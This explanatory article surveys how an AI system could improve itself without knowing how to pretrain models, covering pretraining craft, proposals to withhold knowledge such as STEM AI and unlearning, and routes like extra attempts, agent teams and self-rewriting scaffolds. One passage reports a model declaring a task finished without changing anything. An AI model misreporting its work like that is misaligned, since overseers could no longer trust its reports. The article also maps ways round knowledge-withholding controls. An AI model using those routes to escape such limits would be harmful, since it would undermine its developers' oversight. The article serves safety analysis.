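# How an AI system could improve itself without knowing how to train large models

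## What pretraining craft is and what can be improved without it

An AI system improves itself when it changes itself or builds a successor, and the result performs better than the original. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes that I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design machines more capable than themselves. Self-improvement is usually described as a system training a new model from scratch, which takes practical knowledge that few teams have. A system can also improve in ways that require much less of this knowledge, such as making more attempts at a problem or undergoing some further training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build an AI system for a restricted purpose, such as scientific research, without giving it the knowledge it would need to improve itself. If its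 builders withheld only the knowledge of large-scale training, the system could still improve in these other ways.

### From text to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the weights start out random. The training program feeds the model trillions of tokens of text in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next would have been a little more probable. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge in learning to do so, but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions.

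Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Developers may then use preference optimization, which trains the model on judgments that one answer is better than another, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Commercial models also go through pretraining and then post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning".

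The finished model only turns text into text. To make it an agent, developers surround it with a scaffold made up of prompts, a memory, tools, and the control code that connects them. For example, the scaffold of a programming agent gives the model the task and some files, runs any command it finds in the model's output, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. It repeats this until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness". When developers change the scaffold but not the model's weights, the model is called frozen.

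### One training run

Pretraining craft is the practical know-how of running pretraining at scale. Research papers give a poor picture of it because they report what worked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, gives a much franker account of one run in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how its team made SmolLM3, a small model meant to run on a phone. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, using public datasets and public training software.

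The team made most of its decisions before the training run, using ablations, which are short trial runs that change one thing and hold everything else constant. It ran more than a hundred. A typical one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs); some used the full 3-billion-parameter design and 100 billion tokens. The experiments were necessary because plausible ideas about training data often turn out wrong. Training on scientific preprints, for example, can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent material. Wikipedia gives a lower loss than ordinary web pages because its next word is easier to guess, but that does not make the model more capable. In the team's experience, changes that hurt a small run also hurt a large one, but improvements do not always carry over.

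Then the real run began on 384 GPUs, and within hours training slowed sharply. The 24 terabytes of training data had overfilled the shared storage, which was evicting parts of the dataset while the GPUs still needed them. The team copied the data to local disks and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy, but the slowdowns continued. They also appeared on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and they grew with the number of training steps scheduled, which suggested a problem in the software that feeds data to the model. That software was building one enormous index, so the team replaced it with the loader from their previous model, SmolLM2. The loss then became noisier because the old loader read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The team reshuffled the data and restarted the run.

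For two days everything looked normal. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team tested a saved copy of the model and found that it did worse than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a poorer mix of data. The loss was still falling and test scores were still rising, but the scores were rising too slowly. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so they suspected tensor parallelism, which splits a model's weight matrices across several GPUs. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU and hadn't needed it, but SmolLM3 needed two. Each GPU in the group fills its own share of the weights with random numbers at the start. The code gave every GPU in the group the same random seed, so the shares began with correlated values and the model learned less efficiently.

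To confirm this, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it was consistently worse. They fixed the fault by adding the rank's number to the seed. Finding and fixing it took one day once they noticed the gap in performance. They still threw away the first trillion tokens of training and started over, because the faulty model was on track to roughly match SmolLM2's quality at almost twice the cost.

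The playbook sets out what all this consumed. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Mid-training here means the later stages of the run, when the team added better mathematics and code data and trained the model to handle longer texts. Experiments and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, equal to 58% of the GPU-hours in the main run. (The playbook's text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations, but its table gives 15. The GPU-hours match the table, and using the longer figure would raise the percentage.) The team had already built several language models and had a working recipe from the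 last one, so a newcomer should expect to use more GPU-hours.

### What is on paper and what is not

A good deal of what the team knew is now public. Anyone can look up the architectures, learning rates and batch sizes of the leading open models. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power spent on it, were published years ago. Courses teach some of the practical details. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), an Argonne National Laboratory lecture for users of large computers, warns that converting 2 trillion tokens of text a second time can use up a project's whole allocation of computing time, and that joining datasets end to end, instead of keeping a fixed mixture in every batch, makes a model forget. Much of the rest is contained in code and configuration files. Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 3 from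 Llama 2. A team that copies a proven design benefits from thousands of other people's experiments without having to understand them.

The rest of the craft is judgment, mostly about which experiments to believe and which symptoms to worry about. The seed bug illustrates both. The trial runs of the 3-billion-parameter model had used tensor parallelism and their results had seemed reasonable, so nobody thought to test tensor parallelism separately. The loss curve, which a beginner would watch, looked normal. The team found the bug because they had saved copies of an earlier model to compare with and took the slow improvement seriously. When the loss turned noisy, they recognized the pattern from a shuffling bug some years earlier. Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than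 one that trains a model every year. Team size matters less, since two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today.

Some tacit knowledge does get written down. Anyone who reads the playbook, for example, can now check their seeds. But the playbook also reports that each new run brings new surprises, even for a team that has trained a series of models from StarCoder to SmolLM3, so a list of past surprises is only a partial guide to the next.

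Other know-how is written down but kept secret. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it owes part of its lead to "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. The company considers this advantage hard to replicate. A developer can keep secret documents from an AI system by leaving them out of its training data and denying it access to them. Tacit judgment is harder to withhold this way because it was never in a document, and people acquire it by running experiments. Whether an AI system could acquire it the same way is a question for later.

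Post-training can go wrong too. While preparing SmolLM3, the team accidentally deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from their training data, and found out only by chatting with the model. Reinforcement learning algorithms are also notoriously easy to get subtly wrong. But post-training differs in kind from pretraining because its runs are short enough for developers to experiment on the model they intend to release. In pretraining, they must experiment with smaller models or shorter runs, then commit a month of cluster time based on what they extrapolate from the results. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company's account of its own work, reports that one researcher with one machine reproduced the main stages of SmolLM3-style post-training in a matter of weeks, starting from a base model that someone else had pretrained.

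### The idea of withholding knowledge

Proposals to make AI safer by limiting what it knows are older than today's language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems could already improve AI systems, and suggested that developers use this ability to produce the smallest system that could still learn, rather than a more intelligent one (MDL stands for minimum description length). Such a system would lose its knowledge of the world, since knowledge takes up space and a good learner can do without it. The developers would then teach each copy only one subject, which Drexler called knowledge metering, to produce narrow specialists such as theorem provers or aircraft designers.

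Drexler's scheme requires the compact learner to remain capable of self-improvement, and relies on ignorance of language, politics and the like to keep the specialists harmless. He also distinguished contingent facts from formal knowledge. Contingent facts, such as the vocabulary of Chinese, cannot be worked out from first principles, so a system that lacks them can only learn them from an outside source. He expected the compact learner to retain some formal knowledge, a category in which he placed mathematics and computer science. Pretraining craft includes both kinds of knowledge. How a particular storage system behaves under load is a contingent fact, but a competent reasoner might deduce the harm done by a repeated random seed.

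The proposal closest to an AI confined to science is "STEM AI", described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Its developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it considered nothing else. This was meant to keep it from modeling humans, and so from deceiving them. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, had earlier argued that a system that knows nothing about the people judging its designs can't aim for their approval, so their approval is better evidence that a design is good.

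*An overview of 11 proposals* acknowledges that, under STEM AI, a model limited to its permitted subjects could still create other models that cover more. Also, machine learning is itself a branch of engineering and mathematics, so a purely scientific curriculum would include the theory of self-improvement unless someone removed it.

A further step is to remove pretraining craft from a model, and several people have worked on general methods for removing knowledge. The discussion of *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* includes the ability to self-improve among the things one might remove. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* imagines variants of a single model that have or lack chosen bodies of knowledge, such as virology. Its evidence is discouraging, at least for removal after training. It describes a test in which a model is made to forget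 a set of facts unrelated to one another, then retrained on some of them to see whether the others come back. With every technique tried, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the other facts. The post also concedes that no removal can stop a capable system from rediscovering a fact or reading it in a document. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data.

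Related proposals restrict an AI's goals or uses rather than its knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that may know a great deal but has no goals and can only estimate probabilities. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes confining a system to a domain of application.

A commercial version of withholding pretraining craft already exists, though it limits what users can get from the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against requests for help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chips. At first, Anthropic made the answers to such requests worse without telling users, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company decided to make the safeguards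 visible after protests, and such requests now go to an older model. Anthropic says it worries that Claude would speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, and a separate classifier screens requests for it. Anthropic drew the restriction narrowly enough that it expects the vast majority of AI development and research to be unaffected.

### Weights and scaffold

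To see what lies on the other side of that line, it helps to have a notation. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts, Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ): the prompts p, the memory m with its storage and retrieval rules, the tools T, and the remaining control logic g, such as scheduling and safety limits.

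An agent improves itself, on this account, in two phases. It first runs on some tasks, and the run yields a signal E, which may be a record of successes and failures, a critique, or a proposed edit. An update rule U then uses the signal to make a lasting change. The change can fall on the weights while the scaffold stays fixed:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θ₁, …, θₜ; E), Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ

or on the scaffold while the weights stay fixed:

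Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ; E), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

A change counts as self-improvement here only if it lasts beyond the task, as when an agent saves a good plan to memory instead of forgetting it once the job is done. Updates to the weights tend to be slow, expensive and general in their effects. Updates to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo, but they depend more on the setting.

Some recent systems change both the scaffold and the weights instead of holding one fixed. *SIA* (2026) improves the scaffold until the gains level off, then updates the weights. *Evo²* (2026) alternates between the two. The model proposes edits to its scaffold, is trained on the outcomes of those edits, and then proposes the next round.

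Nothing in the notation forbids an update that discards θₜ altogether and grows new weights from random numbers. That would be pretraining, and it is the one update that calls for pretraining craft. There are five other routes:

1. With more attempts, search and tools at run time, the same model tries a problem repeatedly or checks its work with a program, and some procedure picks out the best result.
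2. With a better scaffold, the system rewrites its own prompts, tools and control code around a frozen model.
3. With training data it makes itself, the model produces answers, a check discards the bad ones, and further training on the rest changes the weights.
4. With distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher).
5. With fine-tuning, the system trains an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, and leaves most of the engineering to a standard software library or a hosted service.

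All five methods need a model that somebody has already pretrained. Extra attempts and scaffold changes need one to run, self-made data and fine-tuning need one to start from, and distillation normally needs two. Although *SIA* updates weights, it also starts from an existing base model.

This condition is easy to meet at present, because companies release the weights of strong models every few weeks, most of them under permissive licenses. Hugging Face therefore advises people who want to train their own model to spend a few days building on an existing one first, and to pretrain only if prompting, tools and post-training all fall short. Even fine-tuning on a trillion tokens, far more than most projects need, costs less than pretraining a new model on ten trillion.

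## More attempts, search and tools at run time

A frozen model often gets a better result when it does more work on each task. Developers call this extra work test-time compute because it happens while the model is running rather than during training. The simplest version is to run the model several times on the same problem. The runs differ because the program around the model picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so one run may avoid a mistake that another makes.

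### Independent attempts

In parallel sampling, a program sends the same task to the model k times, and no attempt sees the others. Researchers measure the outcome with pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of the k attempts solves, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The measure dates from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). To estimate it, researchers run some larger number N of attempts on each task, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn from the N include a correct one:

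1 − (N−c choose k) / (N choose k)

They then average this over all the tasks.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. Five attempts then solve 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the tasks, and twenty solve 99%. Now suppose the model has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. Its accuracy on a single attempt is still 20%, but five attempts solve 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the easier half, which is 46% of all the tasks, and no number of attempts solves more than 50%. So a model's accuracy on a single attempt isn't enough to predict how much repetition will help it.

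A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any answer. The "no chance" half stands for tasks where success is too rare to appear in as many attempts as anyone would pay for. Repetition is therefore mostly elicitation, which means making a model succeed more reliably on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Expansion would mean solving tasks that it fails even with many attempts.

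In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, one model solved 15.9% of the issues in a single attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. The far smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems, though a model that tries 10,000 times will hit some short numerical answers by luck. On the programming problems, where luck helps much less, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

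They also found that pass@k often grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each equal gain takes several times as many attempts as the last. A program can use less computation by matching the effort to the difficulty of the task. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), doing so made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as keeping the best of N attempts. On problems that a small model already solved some of the time, extra computation could help it outperform a model 14 times larger.

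### Picking out the right attempt

A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the final accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = P(some attempt is right) × P(the chosen attempt is right, given that some attempt is)

In the example with a 20% chance on every task, the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is 67%. If the program chooses among the five at random, it has a 30% chance of choosing a correct attempt when there is one. Multiplying the two gives 20%, the same as a single attempt, so extra attempts help only if the program chooses better than chance.

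If the answers are short, the program can take a majority vote. But extra votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy after selection levelled off when they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy after selection rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, whether they used voting or a separate model trained to score answers. The same happens with newer selectors. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised pass@k on a hard set of problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, while accuracy with a trained selector stayed at 38%.

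The model can also judge its own attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by roughly half, but that the models often failed to pick the successful attempt. When GPT-5 judged the attempts instead, it generally did worse than the models that made them. The paper suggests that a model can assess its own way of working more easily than another model's.

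Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the same attempts. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, which gave 500 cases with three programs each.

| How the final program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model reads all three and names one | 376 |
| Same, but keep the first program if the model names none | 437 |
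| Run the example tests printed with the problem | 453 |
| A perfect choice | 457 |

When the model chose among its own attempts, it did worse than with a single attempt, mainly because it often ran out of budget or returned no usable choice. Adding one line of code to handle that failure made it do better than a single attempt. Choosing by running the example tests worked better still and cost 12 to 49% less, since no model had to read the candidates. On mathematics problems, which have no such tests, self-judgment and voting performed about equally well.

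A wrong program can pass its tests. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability f. If a system retries until an attempt passes, its final answer is right with probability p/(p + f). With p = 20% and f = 5%, that is 80%. For a weaker model with p = 5% and the same f, it is 50%. Allowing more attempts can't raise these limits, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

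Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry against HumanEval's ordinary tests, then graded the accepted programs with a much more thorough hidden set. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited retries. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts are harder, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false. Better tests would raise these limits. Proof checkers avoid the problem because a formal proof that passes is correct, so a system can keep trying for as long as its budget allows.

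### Building on earlier attempts

In sequential refinement, the scaffold puts the previous attempt, or a summary of it, into the text for the next one, along with any feedback. This can do harm as well as good. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

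Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, and a model that starts at 80% loses 4. A more accurate model therefore needs better feedback for revision to help.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the value of feedback. It also reports that automatically rewriting the scaffold did no better than extra attempts on the same tasks and budget. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs for agents. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

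| | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 68.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Tests available | 67.6 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

Without tests, revision barely helped, and the model did better by making fresh attempts and picking its favorite. Building on earlier work became more effective once the model had tests, because it learned after each failure that something was wrong. These were the benchmark's own tests, which decide the final score, so the lower row shows the gain from a perfect verifier, which few real tasks have.

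Tree search combines parallel and sequential work. In a method called tree of thoughts, the model proposes several next steps and rates each partial solution, and a search program selects which one to extend and when to go back. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that this method costs about 100 times as much to run as a plain answer.

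Agents refine their work as they go, so developers can also improve results by letting them run longer. In *SWE-Master* (2026), software agents improved markedly as their limit rose from 25 to 150 turns, but with little gain beyond 125. Li and colleagues saw similar plateaus across search, coding, reasoning and tool use. As the record of earlier steps grew, agents began to fail tasks they had solved with a smaller budget. Summaries of progress and advice from GPT-5 raised scores but did not remove the plateau.

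*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares long sessions with independent attempts to find out when an agent would do better to start afresh. It uses the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each of n + m independent attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the task.

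They then ran four commercial agents on fourteen open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which means they were building on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all of them had fallen below that rate, so fresh attempts would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. In a programming contest that ran for days, the best human contestants kept improving after the agents had stopped improving much, and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem while they work on it in a way that these agents did not.

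How long a method takes to answer can matter as well as how many tokens it uses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that one long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than voting over parallel attempts, but the parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

### Several agents on one task

Parallel agents can also divide up the work or share what they find. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it included a setting called ultra that runs four agents at once by default. A primary agent hands out parts of the task, the others work on them in parallel, and the primary agent combines their results, as OpenAI explains in a guide for developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives these scores:

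| Benchmark | What it tests | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a command line | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in complex software | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gains look small partly because one agent already solves most of the tasks. The extra agents removed between 11% and 28% of the remaining failures. OpenAI says the setting uses more tokens to get better and faster results, which can be expensive at $30 per million output tokens. If each of the four agents does as much work as one agent would alone, the bill is four times as large. Agentpedia, a site for developers, reports that a multi-agent version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached 93.3% on BrowseComp, while OpenAI's comparison lists 88% for that model.

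*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to arrange a large number of agents. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and worked on twelve long tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and formalizing a mathematical proof. Each task had a program that scored every submission, and each agent had 12 hours. The paper compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members could post results to a shared forum. Only the best submission from each arrangement counted on each task.

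The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The reason lies in how slowly the best of many attempts improves. If single scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. The best of 10 attempts lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. It can therefore pay to make each attempt better, even at ten times the price. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points and a team of ten averaged 79.0.

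A single team of 100 did 8 to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on the four tasks where the researchers tried both. A single team makes only one independent attempt, and its members tend to copy each other until they all pursue the same solution. Teams in which one agent managed the work and the others could not communicate directly did worse than lone agents on all three tasks tested. OpenAI's primary agent has a similar role but improves results, so the effect of a manager may depend on the model or on how easily a task divides.

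On the proof task, the best of these teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of 100 agents working alone scored 19.0, with the same weights and the same number of agents. At least at this budget, the teams achieved some things that repeated solo attempts could not, which complicates the idea that running a model more only elicits what it can already do.

### Tools

A model calls a tool by writing text that the scaffold acts on, just as a programming agent runs a command. The prompt lists the available tools and the inputs each one takes. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a central program keeps a register of all the tools, forwards each call to the server that runs the tool, and returns the result in a common format.

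| Tool | What goes in | What comes back | Does it add information the weights lack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A program and its data | Output or an error message | Only if the program reads or measures something outside itself |
| Retrieval or web search | A query | Passages of text | Yes, including facts newer than the training data |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | No new facts, but a reliable verdict |
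| A stronger model | A question or a draft | An answer or a critique | Yes, whatever the other model knows and the caller does not |

Running a program is very useful for long calculations, where models make mistakes and computers rarely do. The result isn't new information in a strict sense, because it follows from what the model wrote. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.6% without a Python tool and 83.4% with one. Code can also bring in facts from outside. A program that times a disk or trains a small network returns a measurement that nobody could have deduced from first principles. In Drexler's terms, calculation and proof checking help a model with formal knowledge, while documents, measurements and other models supply contingent facts.

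Retrieval helps most when a question depends on knowledge the model never learned. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.8% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by CodingFleet. The choice of tools also matters. Li and colleagues describe an agent with only a web search that made six rounds of queries about a language model and found a superficial description. Another agent, which had a tool for searching Hugging Face's catalogue, retrieved the full record. But a long list of tools can confuse a model. Most of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored 10 to 30% lower, in relative terms, when they had to choose from every domain's tools at once.

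Tools can improve a model as much as a great deal of extra training. Toolformer was an early model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, without tools, matching its performance on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates would have taken more than 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Current models can generally call tools already, so a system can usually add one just by connecting it and describing it in the prompt.

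### What it takes and where it stops

None of these methods requires knowing how to train a model. Calling a model in a loop, running tests and keeping the best result are ordinary programming tasks, which current models do well. Hosted services can also do some of this work. For example, OpenAI's API can run several agents and merge their results in a single request. An AI system that doesn't know how to pretrain a model could therefore use these methods as readily as any other programmer, if it had access to a model and money to run it.

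The cost of extra attempts recurs with every task. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, an attempt that writes 100,000 tokens costs $3, so a hundred attempts at one problem cost $300. Using a better model is often cheaper. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, write three answers to each mathematics problem and choose among them. It solved 52 of 60 problems at 17.6 cents each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 at 10.3 cents each with a single answer. On 160 office-style tasks carried out through apps, Opus completed 148, while Flash completed at most 82 with any of the ways of using extra computation that Yang and colleagues tried.

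The small Qwen model did better against a stronger rival, with its teams beating GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost on four of the eight tasks where Wang, Chen and colleagues compared them. Those tasks had a scorer that could rank every submission, and a bad attempt did no damage. The app tasks had no scorer to consult during the attempt, and an agent could not undo its actions, so it had to choose one plan and carry it out. Extra attempts help most where checking is easy and failure is harmless, as in much of mathematics and programming, and least where an agent gets one chance.

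Extra attempts, search and tool use don't change the model's weights, so the next task starts from the same point and takes just as much computation, even if it closely resembles the last one. Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task, so extra attempts don't qualify on their own. They contribute to self-improvement only when the system keeps what it found, either by saving a useful method in its scaffold or by training the model on its successful attempts.

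## Agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code

A scaffold consists of text and code, so a model that can program can edit it. Developers used to do all of this editing by hand, reading records of failed runs and then adjusting a prompt or a tool. In several systems built since 2025, language models do most of it.

### The loop

These systems differ in detail but follow the same basic steps:

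1. Run the agent on a set of tasks and save a trace of each attempt, meaning a full record of its messages, commands and results.
2. Have a model read the failures and work out what went wrong.
3. Have a model propose an edit to the scaffold.
4. Run the edited agent on test tasks.
5. Keep the edit if the results are good enough, discard it if not, and start again.

In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the weights θ stay fixed while the loop searches for the scaffold Σ with the highest expected score:

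max over Σ of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the trace of an attempt at it, and r is the score.

The second step is hard because a failed run may come from a flaw in the scaffold, a gap in the model's ability or bad luck. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. If the model identified the right fix but the editing tool rejected its format, or if the model solved the task on one retry and ran out of turns on another, the scaffold probably caused the failure. If every tool worked and every retry still failed on the substance of the problem, the loop should leave the scaffold unchanged. A system that adds a rule after every failure ends up with a long list of instructions, some contradictory and some aimed at problems that never existed.

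### Prompts and memory

The prompt is the easiest part to edit. *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, presents a prompt optimizer that samples some of a system's runs, including the reasoning and tool outputs, and has a model describe in plain language what went wrong. The optimizer then proposes a new prompt and tests it. It also draws on the Pareto frontier of its earlier attempts, which is the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every task. For example, if one prompt is good at geometry and another at algebra, the optimizer can combine the lessons of both.

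GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, with far fewer runs than GRPO's 24,000. A likely reason is that GRPO reduces each run to a score, whereas GEPA's written diagnoses can explain why a run failed. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer of the time, by more than 10%.

A model can ignore its prompt. Shah and Kathrotia gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a bare 142-line scaffold, and it solved only 2 of 40 held-out bugs from SWE-bench Lite. In most runs, the model used up its 12 turns rereading large files. In the rest, it declared the task finished without changing anything. An optimizer that could only add written rules told the model never to finish with an empty or untested change. The model then solved 1 of the 40, and on one of the two software projects it stopped without testing its work twice as often as before. When the optimizer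 could edit code instead, it made the scaffold shorten old tool outputs and prevent the model from finishing until the changed files compiled and a test run succeeded. With these edits, the model solved 16 of the 40.

Memory lets an agent carry information from one task to the next. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the model reflects on its results and keeps notes for later use. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, tested ACE on classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from a description of the case. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, saw labelled examples one at a time and then had to label new cases. ACE reached an average accuracy of 40.9% and added 50,800 tokens to the model's input. Pasting in all the examples reached 40.8% with a quarter as many tokens. Lee and colleagues' own method, which rewrites the code that decides what to store and what to show the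 model, reached 48.6% with 11,400 tokens. On these tasks, choosing the right material for each case worked better than accumulating notes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent can also edit its whole program, including the tools it uses for editing. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. A real agent can't produce such proofs, since an extra tool may help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and kept many variants, an idea borrowed from evolution.

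Their system started with a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system kept an archive of working agents and repeated the following steps 80 times.

**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, but favors agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score α and n working children, the weight is

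w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of becoming a parent.

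**Editing.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of the parent's failed attempt at a task, along with the hidden tests and their results. It then describes one general improvement, written like an issue that a programmer would file. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, as it would for any other programming task.

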